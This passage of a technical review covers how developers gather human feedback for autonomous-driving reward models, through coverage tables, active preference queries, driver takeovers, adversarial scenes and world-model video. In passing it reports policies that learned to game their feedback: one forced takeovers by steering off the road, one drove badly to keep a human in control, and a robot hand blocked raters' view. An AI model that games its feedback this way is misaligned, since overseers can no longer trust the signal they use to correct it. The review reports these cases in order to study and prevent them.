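|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, clear, day, light traffic, no event | 8% | 800 | 0 |
| Local road, clear, day, light traffic, pedestrian in the road | 0.1% | 10 | 20,000 |
| Arterial road, rain, dusk, dense traffic, cut-in | 0.02% | 2 | 140,000 |
| Freeway, rain, unlit at night, light traffic, obstruction | 0.0001% | 0.01 on average | 30 million |

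Some evidence suggests that spreading labels evenly can help. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied agents learning from a fixed dataset in which only some situations could have a reward label. One strategy chose situations according to how often they occurred, as a random sample of driving would. Another gave every situation the same chance of being labeled, which is closer to filling each cell of a coverage table equally. This even strategy worked surprisingly well in problems where rarely visited situations were important.

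Chaudhari and colleagues also compared sets of labels and found that the most useful ones for producing good policies were along good routes and in situations where the agent had to recover from a mistake. For driving, this suggests adding the car's position as a factor, so that some scenes begin with the car too close to a cyclist or partly over the lane line. However, their problems had a limited number of distinct situations, while driving situations vary continuously.

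A sixth factor with four values would increase the table to 4,096 cells and 122,880 labels. Fewer labels are needed if each pair of values from different factors only has to appear together in at least one labeled cell. For five factors with four values each, 16 chosen cells are enough, or 480 labels at 30 per cell. Rain then appears with every type of road and with every level of light, but not with every combination of the two. This smaller set can miss situations where three factors interact. For example, standing water may be manageable on a slow road at night or on a fast road by day, but very dangerous on a fast road at night, when the car detects it late and has little time to brake.

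The developer can also leave out impossible cells and buy more labels where mistakes would cause the most harm. Frequency alone is a poor guide, because an error that causes a delay of a few seconds in common traffic may matter less than a rare one that kills someone.

### Choosing the most informative comparisons

After choosing the scenes, the developer must also decide which trajectories people should compare. A single scene can offer about 2,000 possible pairs, and labeling many of them would add almost no information to the reward model. Active query selection picks the pairs whose labels are likely to change the reward model most.

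Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned reward functions for simulated driving by asking a person to choose between two trajectories at a time. They began with a large space of possible reward functions and gave more weight to those that agreed with the person's answers. At each step, a program constructed a pair of trajectories for which either choice would remove as much of the remaining weight as possible. This method found the desired reward function faster than methods that did not select or construct their questions this way.

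This rule, called volume removal, often produces questions about very similar trajectories, according to *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for these methods. If two trajectories are nearly identical, every candidate reward function gives each about a 50% chance of being preferred. Under the usual model of noisy answers, either answer then appears to remove half the weight, although the person is only guessing.

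Information gain corrects for this by separating two sources of uncertainty:

information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction - average uncertainty of the individual predictions

A useful question has a high first term and a low second term. The first is high when the learner can't predict the answer, and the second is high when the person would find the question hard even if the learner had an exact model of their preferences.

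| Pair | Predictions of the candidate reward models | First term | Second term | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk merge or cautious merge | Half give the brisk merge 90%, half give it 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Clean pass or near miss | All give the clean pass 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Two nearly identical merges | All give each merge 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Information gain selects the pair that would reveal whether the person prefers brisk or cautious merging. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared it with volume removal in experiments that included a driving simulator and real users. Information gain needed less data and led to fewer wrong answers. Letting people answer "About Equal" greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still learned faster.

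A program can take longer to choose a question than a person takes to answer it. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reports that, in a driving simulator, generating each question took an average of 79.2 seconds when the program optimised them one at a time. Sampling 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and choosing 10 at once reduced this to 5.5 seconds. To choose the 10, the program took the 200 pairs with the most uncertain answers, then repeatedly found the two most similar pairs and dropped the less uncertain one until 10 remained. Part of the time saved came from sampling the pairs in advance, which the slower method did not do.

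Ten people then answered 150 driving questions each. Bıyık and Sadigh found that 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving in their scenario. That is far fewer than the 30,720 labels in the coverage table, but the task was also much smaller. The reward had only four weights, for staying in the lane, speed, heading and distance from other vehicles. The researchers fixed the car's speed, so the program optimised only steering, and the other vehicle followed a fixed path. Selecting good questions also did not guarantee sensible answers. One person preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses if they let the car keep its speed.

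More recent work gives mixed evidence about how many labels active selection saves. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), 20 selected comparisons produced a controller with results close to those from 280, but the controller did not drive a car. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns language models, gives a guarantee in which the number of labels depends on how difficult the problem is. The saving on one task is therefore a poor guide to how many labels another task will need.

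*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested active selection with neural network reward models. A neural network has too many weights to track every possible combination, so the method tracked uncertainty in a reduced set of 200 numbers and sampled 100 candidate reward models from it. The paper compared this method with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 control tasks, including simulated walking and maze navigation, with 60 questions per task. When questions were selected by information gain, active selection matched or beat random selection for all five methods. It did not consistently match or beat random selection under two other common selection rules, including one that picks the pair on which the candidate models disagree most.

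The main tests used answers generated from a known reward with some random error. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of people with different preferences, none of the methods predicted the answers well. This matters for driving because raters often disagree. In the main tests, the five methods also produced policies of similar quality, even though some reward models predicted preferences better. A developer should therefore compare active and random selection on a small set of real driving labels, and check the trained policy as well as the reward model.

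### Conditions outside the search

Both log mining and active selection can leave large gaps without any sign of them. Waymo's rules search recorded driving for events that someone has listed. Bıyık and Sadigh's method selects from trajectories sampled in advance, and Zhou and Biyik's selects from recorded ones. Sadigh and colleagues construct new trajectories, but only for situations that their simulator can represent.

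Conditions missing from a long driving record can still occur. If an event never appears in 6.4 million miles, it could still happen as often as once every 2.1 million miles, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year in similar places would encounter it about 47 times a year.

Active selection may skip a scene that needs labelling, even when the scene is available. Suppose two trajectories have the same speed, heading, lane position and distance from other vehicles, but one goes through deep water. A reward function with only Bıyık and Sadigh's four features gives both the same value, whatever the weights. All candidate models then predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer either trajectory, so the information gain is zero and the program never selects the pair for comparison. A neural network could in principle learn to recognise the water. But if all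 the candidate networks were trained only on dry roads, they may all predict the wrong preference with high confidence, and the information gain will again be close to zero.

The developer can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for scenes that neither the mining rules nor the reward model selected. Some should be random clips from the unflagged logs, and others should fill cells in the coverage table that have few examples, even where the candidate models agree. Generated scenes can fill cells that have no recordings, but someone still has to think of the condition first.

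Comparing the policy's plans with what human drivers did can also reveal unexpected cases. Liu and Feng cite Tesla's "shadow mode" as an example, though they found no published details of how it works. Takeovers can reveal such cases too, since a driver can react to a hazard that no one thought to search for.

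## Collecting feedback from driver takeovers

A driver who takes over from a policy identifies a difficult situation and labels it at the same time. During training, a supervisor watches the policy drive, takes control when it is about to make a mistake and hands control back afterwards.

Suppose a van starts to pull out and the policy keeps its speed, so the supervisor brakes. This gives the learner something like a preference pair, with braking preferred to keeping the speed. It also gives the learner a negative signal about the situation itself, because a good driver would probably have slowed down before braking became urgent.

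Takeover feedback is cheap because the supervisor acts only when the policy fails, and nobody has to generate alternative trajectories or score them later. But a company that hires supervisors also has to pay them for the hours when they only watch. The owner of a car with driver assistance has to watch the road anyway, so each takeover costs the company little more than storing and processing the data.

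Takeovers also come from situations that the policy gets into. A policy trained only on recordings of good driving makes small errors, which lead it into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes larger ones. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, explain that the number of demonstrations needed to match an expert therefore grows with the square of a drive's length. In an older method, DAgger, an expert labels every situation the policy reaches, and the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to the length. But labelling everything is tiring, and many of the labels are redundant. With takeovers, people still correct the policy in situations it gets into, but they choose which ones need correcting.

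### From Expert Intervention Learning to predicted takeovers

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), uses both takeovers and their absence. It assumes that driving is "good enough" whenever the supervisor does not take over. A takeover means that the situation had become bad, and the supervisor's driving then shows a nearly optimal way out. EIL turns both kinds of evidence into constraints on a value function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation. In a real and a simulated driving task, a policy learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples (about one minute) of expert control. The real task was simple, with a small racing robot on a rectangular track. EIL also needs a carefully tuned setting to determine which of the policy's actions led to a later takeover.

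Human-AI copilot optimisation (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) introduced in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trains a value function to rate the human's action above the policy's during each takeover. On its own, this can teach the policy to cause takeovers. The value function describes the human and the policy driving together, so a situation from which the human will rescue the car can look valuable. The policy may then steer off the road whenever it is near the edge, forcing the person to take control. HACO discourages this with a cost at the first step of each takeover:

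cost = 1 - cos(policy's action, human's action)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and the cosine measures how closely the policy's action and the human's point in the same direction. If the policy accelerates straight ahead while the human brakes in a straight line, the cost is 2. If both brake in a straight line, the cost is 0. A fixed cost for every takeover worked less well because people react late. By the time they take control, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost would penalize the correction. The cosine avoids this, but it ignores the size of the action, so the cost is still 0 when both brake in a straight line and the policy brakes far too gently.

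Proxy value propagation (PVP) simplifies the training by giving the human's action a value of +1 and the policy's rejected action a value of −1 (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023, *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*). PVP then spreads these values to earlier steps, including those without a takeover. Each action receives the value of the best action available at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor. If that factor is 0.9, an action one step before the human's correction gets 0.9, and an action two steps before gets 0.81. An action that leads into trouble can therefore still get a high value if the human showed a good way out. As a result, PVP penalises the rejected action more directly than the earlier driving that made the takeover necessary.

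Peng and colleagues tested PVP in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with separate training and test roads. A person controlled the car for 14,600 of 40,000 training steps. On the test roads, the policy then reached its destination without help in 85.7% of drives, compared with 97% for a human driver. The best conventional reinforcement learning method reached 82% after a million training steps, and it crashed about 2,760 times during training, compared with about 77 crashes for PVP. PVP's policy still drove less safely than the human, averaging 0.9 crashes per test drive against 0.39. In CARLA, another simulator, the policy learned to drive within 30 minutes and succeeded in 73% of test drives.

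PVP's successor for mobile robots adds direct imitation of the human's actions. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with 2,000 steps each, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and each experiment took no more than 15 minutes. In a corridor, the trained policy avoided a walking person in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for imitation using the same amount of human data. The four-legged robot also learned to follow a person, and kept up in all 20 trials of a sharp turn that nobody had demonstrated in training. The imitation policy failed every time because its training recordings rarely showed the person leaving the camera's view, so it had not learned what to do next. This is encouraging evidence that corrections can carry over to a new situation, though following a pedestrian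 across an empty car park is much easier than driving in traffic.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, obtained more feedback from each takeover. Their method, PPL, predicts the car's path over the next second if the policy's action continues, and shows it to the supervisor. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor can take over before the car is in danger. After a takeover, PPL records that the human's action was better than the policy's in the current situation and the next few predicted ones.

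How far ahead to copy the preference is a compromise. Copying it further covers more of the dangerous situations that the policy might reach, but the human's action may no longer be right there. A hard turn that avoids a parked car now could put the vehicle into a wall half a second later. Cai and colleagues derived a bound on how far the policy's performance can fall below the human's:

performance gap = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

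Here ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how often the copied preferences are wrong, and δ_dist measures how much the situations in the data differ from those the policy visits. Looking further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In MetaDrive, the best compromise was to look four steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead.

Cai and colleagues also compared several methods with real people supervising, and tested the resulting policies on unseen roads.

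| Method | Steps under human control | Total training steps | Success on unseen roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded driving | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 10,000 | 11% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |

PPL's training took 12 minutes. The imitation policy had nearly seven times as many human steps as PPL but never reached its destination, which shows how much the source of the human data matters. However, the table measures how fast the methods learn, and PVP did much better with 40,000 steps. Zhou co-wrote the papers on HACO, PVP and PPL, so a comparison by another laboratory would be useful. Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation, and they assume that the supervisor always knows and demonstrates the best action.

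### TakeAD

The policies in those driving tests received compact descriptions of their surroundings or simple overhead images. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied takeovers to an end-to-end policy that drives from six cameras. Its supervisor is PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite runs in the background and takes over when it detects a risk of collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2. Each takeover lasts 2 seconds, long enough for the car to return to stable driving. People then remove the few recordings in which the planner itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

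Training has two stages. First, the policy learns to imitate the planner's actions during takeovers, mixed with the original demonstrations so that it keeps its ordinary driving skills. Then preference optimisation, using a variant of DPO that does not compare the policy with its starting version, raises the probability of the planner's action relative to the policy's own most likely action. Imitation makes the right action more likely but does little to suppress the wrong one, and preference optimisation works poorly if the policy has not yet learned a reasonable response. In a comparison of training methods, imitation alone raised the success rate from 25.35% to 29.82%, preference optimisation alone to 33.18%, and the two together to 34.88%.

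Liu and colleagues repeated the process, collecting new takeovers from the latest policy each time. The five rounds produced 8,596, 6,106, 5,799, 6,395 and 6,078 samples. They collected all the samples on training routes, focusing on scenario types where the policy's average driving score was below 60. For the main test, they used Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 separate routes and 44 scenario types. Its driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for violations, while success requires finishing on time without violations. The table also includes results from a separate benchmark, Driving in Occlusion Simulation (DOS), where objects block the view of hazards.

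| Measure | Before takeover training | After takeover training |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.82 | 71.39 |
| Bench2Drive success rate | 25.35% | 40.83% |
| Overtaking | 13.33% | 35.56% |
| Emergency braking | 36.67% | 56.67% |
| DOS driving score | 68.17 | 76.67 |

The DOS result suggests that the improvement extended beyond the benchmark that guided development. However, the open-loop distance from reference trajectories rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so a developer who looked only at that metric would have concluded that takeover training made the policy worse.

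The gains stopped after the fourth round, when the policy was still failing about 59% of the Bench2Drive routes. The supervisor, PDM-Lite, succeeds on 83.49%, so its ability was not the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to missing inputs. Their policy detects traffic lights but not their colour, and it receives no detailed route points. More feedback cannot supply this information. If PDM-Lite stops at a red light and drives through a green one, the policy receives opposite corrections for situations it cannot distinguish. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the inputs and running further rounds.

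The planner is also a much more reliable supervisor than a person, because it isn't subject to fatigue or distraction and has data on pedestrians a driver couldn't see, such as one hidden behind a van. TakeAD therefore shows what a policy can learn from consistent, well-informed takeovers, but not how much it would learn from ordinary drivers.

### Takeovers in production cars

Carmakers can collect takeovers from ordinary drivers on a large scale, and some have taken part in published work on them. Li Auto's researchers, as described earlier, used takeovers to find scenes for training. Staff of a Changan company co-wrote TakeAD. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which also has a contributor from Changan, trained a policy on 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chinese cities including Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The recordings run from 30 seconds before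 each takeover to 30 seconds after it and total about 186 hours.

Navigation accounted for 35.8% of takeovers, for example when the car was about to miss a turn. Lane changes accounted for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Many takeovers therefore had little to do with rare hazards. Drivers also sometimes took over when the policy's plan was reasonable, or waited until the car was already doing something wrong. A policy that imitates the recordings can learn to avoid harmless manoeuvres or to react late.

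Ren and colleagues corrected for this by changing the training targets. For moments in the 6 seconds before a takeover, software generated alternative trajectories, some of which started the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, so a turn that fits one part of a bend may take the car off the road if it starts that much sooner. The software therefore also included the policy's own plans, and random variations of them, among the alternatives.

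A separate model then scored all the candidates. It learned from normal driving to recognize trajectories that resembled good human driving, and it learned from takeovers to give lower scores to the driving that preceded them. Its training did not treat any particular alternative as better, because the car had never fully carried out the policy's other plans. The software replaced a recorded trajectory only if another candidate scored clearly higher, which happened for about 34% of the targets before takeovers. Finally, Ren and colleagues retrained the part of the policy that plans and selects trajectories.

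They tested the result in closed loop on reconstructions of real takeover scenes held out of training. The original policy succeeded in 70.87% of 587 scenes. Direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and the corrected targets raised it to 81.60%. Direct imitation helped most with unprotected left turns, but it reduced success when other vehicles cut in from 86.94% to 84.90%, a difference of about five scenes. The corrected targets raised success in those scenes to 92.65%. Replacing targets only when the improvement was clear worked better than replacing them more freely.

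These results are the best evidence here that imperfect takeovers from real drivers can improve a policy. They do not show how the policy performs in conditions that produced no takeovers, because every test scene came from a takeover log. The other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded paths, so they could not respond to the new policy.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of them from Xiaomi's electric vehicle business, addressed late reactions differently in *Learning from Mistakes*. They used a policy that describes its next move in words before planning a path. They had no correct driving action to copy for the second before each takeover, so for that second they trained only the description. "Decelerate" might become "stop now to avoid a collision", and the policy then plans its path from those words. Compared with the model they started from, the average time to collision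 was 11.76% longer and the Bench2Drive driving score was 4.93 points higher, at 89.72. PDM-Lite again acted as the supervisor, so the takeovers came from a program and not from Xiaomi's customers.

### What the absence of a takeover proves

Most driving passes without a takeover. EIL treats this driving as good enough, while PVP treats it as matching human preferences. Both interpretations depend on the supervisor paying attention and being able to recognise danger. Peng and colleagues list the supervisor's attention throughout training as one of PVP's assumptions.

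The absence of a takeover is weaker evidence of safe driving when supervisors miss more of the dangerous manoeuvres. Suppose 1% of a policy's manoeuvres on dry roads are dangerous, and the supervisor takes over in 70% of the dangerous ones and, needlessly, in 1% of the safe ones. If no takeover occurs, the chance that a manoeuvre was dangerous falls from 1% to 0.3%. Now suppose that 20% of manoeuvres on black ice are dangerous, but the supervisor takes over in only 30% of them because the road just looks wet. Without a takeover, the chance of danger falls only from 20% to 15%. Software that labels both manoeuvres as approved would give the very weak evidence from ice the same weight as the evidence from dry roads.

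Many takeovers may be unnecessary. With the same numbers, 59% of takeovers on the dry roads would interrupt safe driving. The supervisor rarely interrupts a safe manoeuvre, but safe manoeuvres are so much more common than unsafe ones that the mistaken takeovers outnumber the justified ones. Developers should therefore have people review samples of both takeovers and uninterrupted driving, with extra clips from conditions where hazards are hard to see.

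A falling takeover rate is also ambiguous. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which extends HACO's approach, takeovers became less frequent during training, and after 20,000 steps the rate was 0.2, compared with 0.3 for HACO. The policy may have improved, but the rate would also fall if supervisors became tired or got used to how it drove. People supervising early versions of PVP did find randomly varying actions exhausting to monitor, so Peng and colleagues removed the randomness. Tests without a supervisor can show whether the driving has improved.

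Even an attentive supervisor provides little information about driving that is merely acceptable. A passenger might find the braking unpleasant but not bad enough to take over. The absence of a takeover therefore cannot distinguish good driving from tolerable driving, as comparisons or scores can.

### Situations the policy never reaches

Drivers can correct a policy only in situations it encounters. If it is too cautious to overtake, nobody will correct its overtaking. If a later update makes it bolder, it may enter situations for which it has no feedback. If drivers switch the system off before fog or heavy snow, the logs contain neither corrections nor approvals for those conditions. Takeovers reduce the work of labelling a flooded road at night, but a car still has to reach one with the policy in control. TakeAD could run its policy on difficult routes in a simulator, but a carmaker cannot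 choose what its customers encounter.

Early takeovers create another gap. A supervisor who always brakes well before a hazard keeps the car safe, but the policy gets no experience of recovering when it is too close. PPL partly fills this gap by copying the correction to predicted situations, but only for a fraction of a second. Its simpler prediction method assumes that all other road users stay still. In MetaDrive, this worked almost as well as using the full simulator, but a pedestrian or an oncoming car can move a long way in a second.

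A takeover prevents the outcome that would show whether it was necessary. The driver may have avoided a crash or interrupted a policy that was about to brake by itself. Peng and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot give the rejected action a reward of −1, because the car never carried it out and nobody knows what situation would have followed. When they gave only the human's actions a reward of +1, the policy learned to drive badly to keep the human in control at all times.

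Simulation can estimate what would have happened without the takeover. Gao and colleagues reconstructed takeover scenes and tried different actions over the next 2 seconds, with a penalty for collisions. But the other road users in their simulation also repeated recorded movements, so they could not respond to the car by making room for it. On a public road, the only direct way to find out is to let the policy continue, which a supervisor cannot do when someone might get hurt.

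## Getting judgements on dangerous situations

Danger and rarity leave different gaps in the labels. A fleet will record a rare situation if it drives far enough. If a lorry sheds part of its load in front of the car once every million miles, the developer can expect about 100 recordings of it after 100 million miles. But if the driver brakes or steers away every time, no recording shows the car driving on, and another 100 million miles won't change that. Recordings of very common scenes can also lack a dangerous manoeuvre. For example, a car could pull out in front of oncoming traffic at almost any junction, but careful drivers don't do it.

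*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that even the risky encounters in driving logs almost always end safely, because the people who record the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. According to *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026), recordings of expert drivers show a good action for each scene but give few comparisons with similar unsafe ones. For example, a path one metre to the left of the expert's may look almost the same but hit a cyclist. Before people can compare the two paths, someone has to produce the dangerous one without putting anyone at risk.

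### Imagined trajectories and driving simulators

The cheapest way to get these judgements is to draw the trajectory over a recorded scene, as Waymo does. The scene is real, and raters can safely judge even a path that hits the side of a lorry. But the other road users don't react, which can make a trajectory look more or less dangerous than it is. If the car brakes hard, the van behind can appear to hit it when a real driver would have avoided the crash. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error in simulation, where a planner accelerates when it should yield and still avoids a collision. A replay is most believable for the first second or so, before anyone nearby would have had time to respond.

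In a driving simulator, traffic can respond to the car, and crashes, such as PVP's during training, hurt nobody. A developer can also show the same near miss to 50 people. However, simulated road users respond only in the ways someone programmed or trained them to, and a simulator that models standing water poorly will give the wrong outcome on a flooded road. The person at the wheel also knows that a crash is harmless, and may accept gaps in traffic that would frighten them on a real road.

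### Driving badly on purpose

In an early project, *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (2019), Beck, Littman and Papakipos had a human driver make the mistakes. They collected an hour of driving: 20 minutes of good driving, 20 minutes of weaving, and 20 minutes of moving to one side of the road, straightening out and returning to the middle. The driver could get the car into poor positions without leaving the road, whereas a policy exploring by itself might drive off it.

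A critic, called the backseat driver, then judged the steering. Naming the correct angle is hard for someone whose steering has no effect on the car, so the critic only turned a wheel towards where the car should have steered more. Software scaled this correction, c, to lie between −1 and 1 and converted it into a score:

score = 1 - |c| if the correction and the car's steering have the same direction

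score = -|c| if they have opposite directions

If the car steers left and the critic wants 0.3 more to the left, the action scores 0.7. If the car steers right and the critic turns 0.3 to the left, it scores −0.3. Beyond a small tolerance, a car that is right to steer left but does so too sharply also scores −0.3, so the rule scores turning too much far lower than turning too little.

Training moves the policy towards actions with positive scores and away from those with negative scores, but a negative score doesn't show which direction would be better. In Beck and colleagues' example, the best steering value is 1, the recorded mistake is −1 and the policy currently predicts −2, so moving the policy away from the mistake also moves it further from the best value.

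Even so, policies trained on both kinds of driving lasted over 1.5 times as long before crashing or leaving the road as policies trained to imitate only the good driving. The task was lane following in a simulator, and the bad driving was mild. The method suits small errors and recoveries better than collisions, because a person can safely weave on an empty road but can't safely show what happens when a car runs a red light in traffic.

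### Adversarially generated scenes

Software can make a recorded scene dangerous by changing what another road user does. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which an attacker and a driving policy train against each other in MetaDrive, on scenes converted from Waymo's recordings. The attacker generates several paths for another road user. A program estimates how much reward the policy would earn against each path by comparing the path with the policy's recent trajectories in the same scene. In each pair of paths, the one with the lower estimated reward is marked as preferred, and the attacker trains on these pairs with a version of DPO. A penalty for straying from the original traffic model discourages absurd behaviour. The policy then trains against the updated attacker, and the cycle repeats.

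The researchers measured how often three kinds of driver collided in the generated scenes.

| Driver of the test car | Collisions in recorded traffic | Collisions in ADV-0's scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 16.8% | 40.7% |
| Simple rule-based driver that reacts to traffic | 19.0% | 45.8% |
| Car that repeats its recorded path | Not reported | 91.1% |

The car that could not react collided about twice as often as the rule-based driver. Raters who judge trajectories in traffic that does not react may therefore see many crashes that a real driver would have prevented.

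Training against the attacker also made policies safer in simulation. Averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms, the crash rate in recorded traffic was 15.9% for policies trained with ADV-0 and 20.9% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. In ADV-0's scenes, the rates were 28.9% and 37.4%, respectively.

A program computed all the preference labels that trained ADV-0's attacker, and the main results include no human ratings of the scenes. In a check against full simulation, the program ranked 80% of pairs correctly. Its labels record which of two scenes lowers a hand-written reward more, but not whether a crash was avoidable or what a careful driver would have done. If another car swerves into the policy's path from 5 metres away, there may be no good response to learn. A developer could use ADV-0 to find scenes and then ask people whether the other driver's behaviour is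 believable and which response is best.

### Video from world models

A driving world model generates video of what a car's cameras would see if the car followed a given trajectory. Raters could use this video to watch a dangerous manoeuvre from the driver's viewpoint and see how other road users respond. But a model trained on driving that ended safely tends to generate safe endings, even for dangerous manoeuvres.

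*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Each model received the view 0.5 seconds before impact and the path the car took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. When a van crossed the car's path, Vista made the van vanish and GEM brought the car to a stop. A rater would see a harmless clip and might approve a trajectory that had ended in a crash. GEM's error would also pair the rater's judgement of a car that stopped with a stored trajectory that kept going.

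The researchers trained their own model on ordinary driving and 6,194 crash clips, with extra weight on the parts of the image showing other road users. It generated a collision in 86% of the crash scenes and in 8% of 50 crash-free clips from the same collection of videos. *ReSim* (2025) instead adds simulator recordings in which software picks the steering and speed at random, to give a world model examples of bad driving that human recordings lack.

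World models also have coverage gaps. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 40,000 ten-second clips and found that a rare context often appeared in only a few clips, in many cases fewer than five. General training did not make the model reliable on such cases, so they fine-tuned it separately for each one, on an equal mix of rare and ordinary clips. Adding 500 generated clips of trucks carrying trees to 50,000 real clips raised the share of these trucks that a perception system detected from 1.0% to 69.7%. This improvement in detection is not evidence that the model can generate a realistic accident behind such a truck. An automatic judge assessed how well the videos matched their instructions. The developer also has to know about the rare case and have a few clips of it before fine-tuning.

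### How far raters agree

Few driving studies report how well people agree about danger, and those that do have given annotators different questions. Sun and colleagues used 151 of Waymo's difficult scenes. Annotators saw a planned trajectory next to the recorded driver's path and judged whether the plan added any threat. Three researchers from the project reached 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two people from outside the project were less consistent, and two of the researchers had given noisier labels until they received more examples. The team had already removed scenes with obvious uncertainty about what would happen next, so agreement on all of Waymo's difficult scenes would probably be lower.

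In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed every acceptable response to an obstacle. When the obstacle was a living thing, their lists were identical in 79% of cases. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where staying in the lane cautiously, steering round the hazard and stopping could each seem reasonable. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated activations of an automatic emergency braking system. They gave identical ratings for over two-thirds of activations, although they saw only boxes moving on a top-down view. The researchers suggest that camera images could improve agreement.

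Better displays and training can reduce some of this disagreement. In Sun and colleagues' study, some annotators mistook a two-way road for a one-way road, and others missed a drift towards traffic cones because they had not looked closely with the magnifier. But more training will not settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared a car that legally overtook a slow vehicle with one that stayed behind it. Choosing the overtaking car requires some trust in its ability to return to its lane, so two raters who see the same traffic can choose differently if one assumes a more capable car. Their answers may also become outdated as the policy improves.

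Researchers sometimes remove unusual answers. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) reports 141,628 risk ratings from 2,164 people on a scale from 0 to 10, after excluding sequences of ratings that were inconsistent with the group's. This makes sense for estimating how risky an event feels to most people, but it could exclude someone who noticed a hazard that others missed. A majority vote has the same weakness. If six raters accept a close pass and four call it dangerous, the final label is "acceptable". Developers should record the split and have someone review the clip.

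Discarding disputed scenes altogether makes the remaining ones look easy. After Sun and colleagues removed the scenes on which their annotators disagreed, a model trained to copy the human labels reached 100% accuracy on its test scenes. This result does not show how the model would do on the scenes people found hardest.

### Hindsight and speed

Raters, including Waymo's, often know how a scene ended. Sun and colleagues' annotators saw video of only the preceding second, but they also saw the recorded driver's path, which showed how that driver handled what came next. The team found this path essential for stable labels, but it may also lead annotators to agree for the wrong reason, by treating a choice that happened to work as the right one.

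Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked bus once in every 50 times a car approaches it. In the other 49 recordings, slowing down will look unnecessary, and a rater who follows Waymo's rules might deduct a point for it. A reward model trained on those scores would learn to prefer not slowing down. To avoid this, the developer can stop the clip when the car has to decide, ask the rater for a judgement, then show the rest and ask again. The first answer depends only on what the car could have known, and the second can reveal something the rater misread.

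Speed and distance are also difficult to judge from images. People outside Sun and colleagues' project struggled to tell how the car would move when they saw its path drawn over camera pictures. Small errors matter because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 20 metres from 60 km/h, so a rater who mistakes 60 km/h for 50 km/h will expect the car to stop about 6 metres earlier than it can. Showing speeds and distances as numbers would help, as would a top-down view beside the video.

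In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed partial information among the limits of human evaluators. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and an object instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, a driving plan could look clear from the front camera but cut across the path of a cyclist visible only from the side.

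### When every candidate brakes

Even perfect raters can judge only the trajectories they are shown. If a crate falls onto the road 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, and the software offers three trajectories that all brake immediately, raters can compare only those three.

| Candidate | Deceleration | Speed on reaching the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 3 m/s² | 47 km/h |
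| Firm braking | 5 m/s² | 36 km/h |
| Hard braking | 7 m/s² | 18 km/h |

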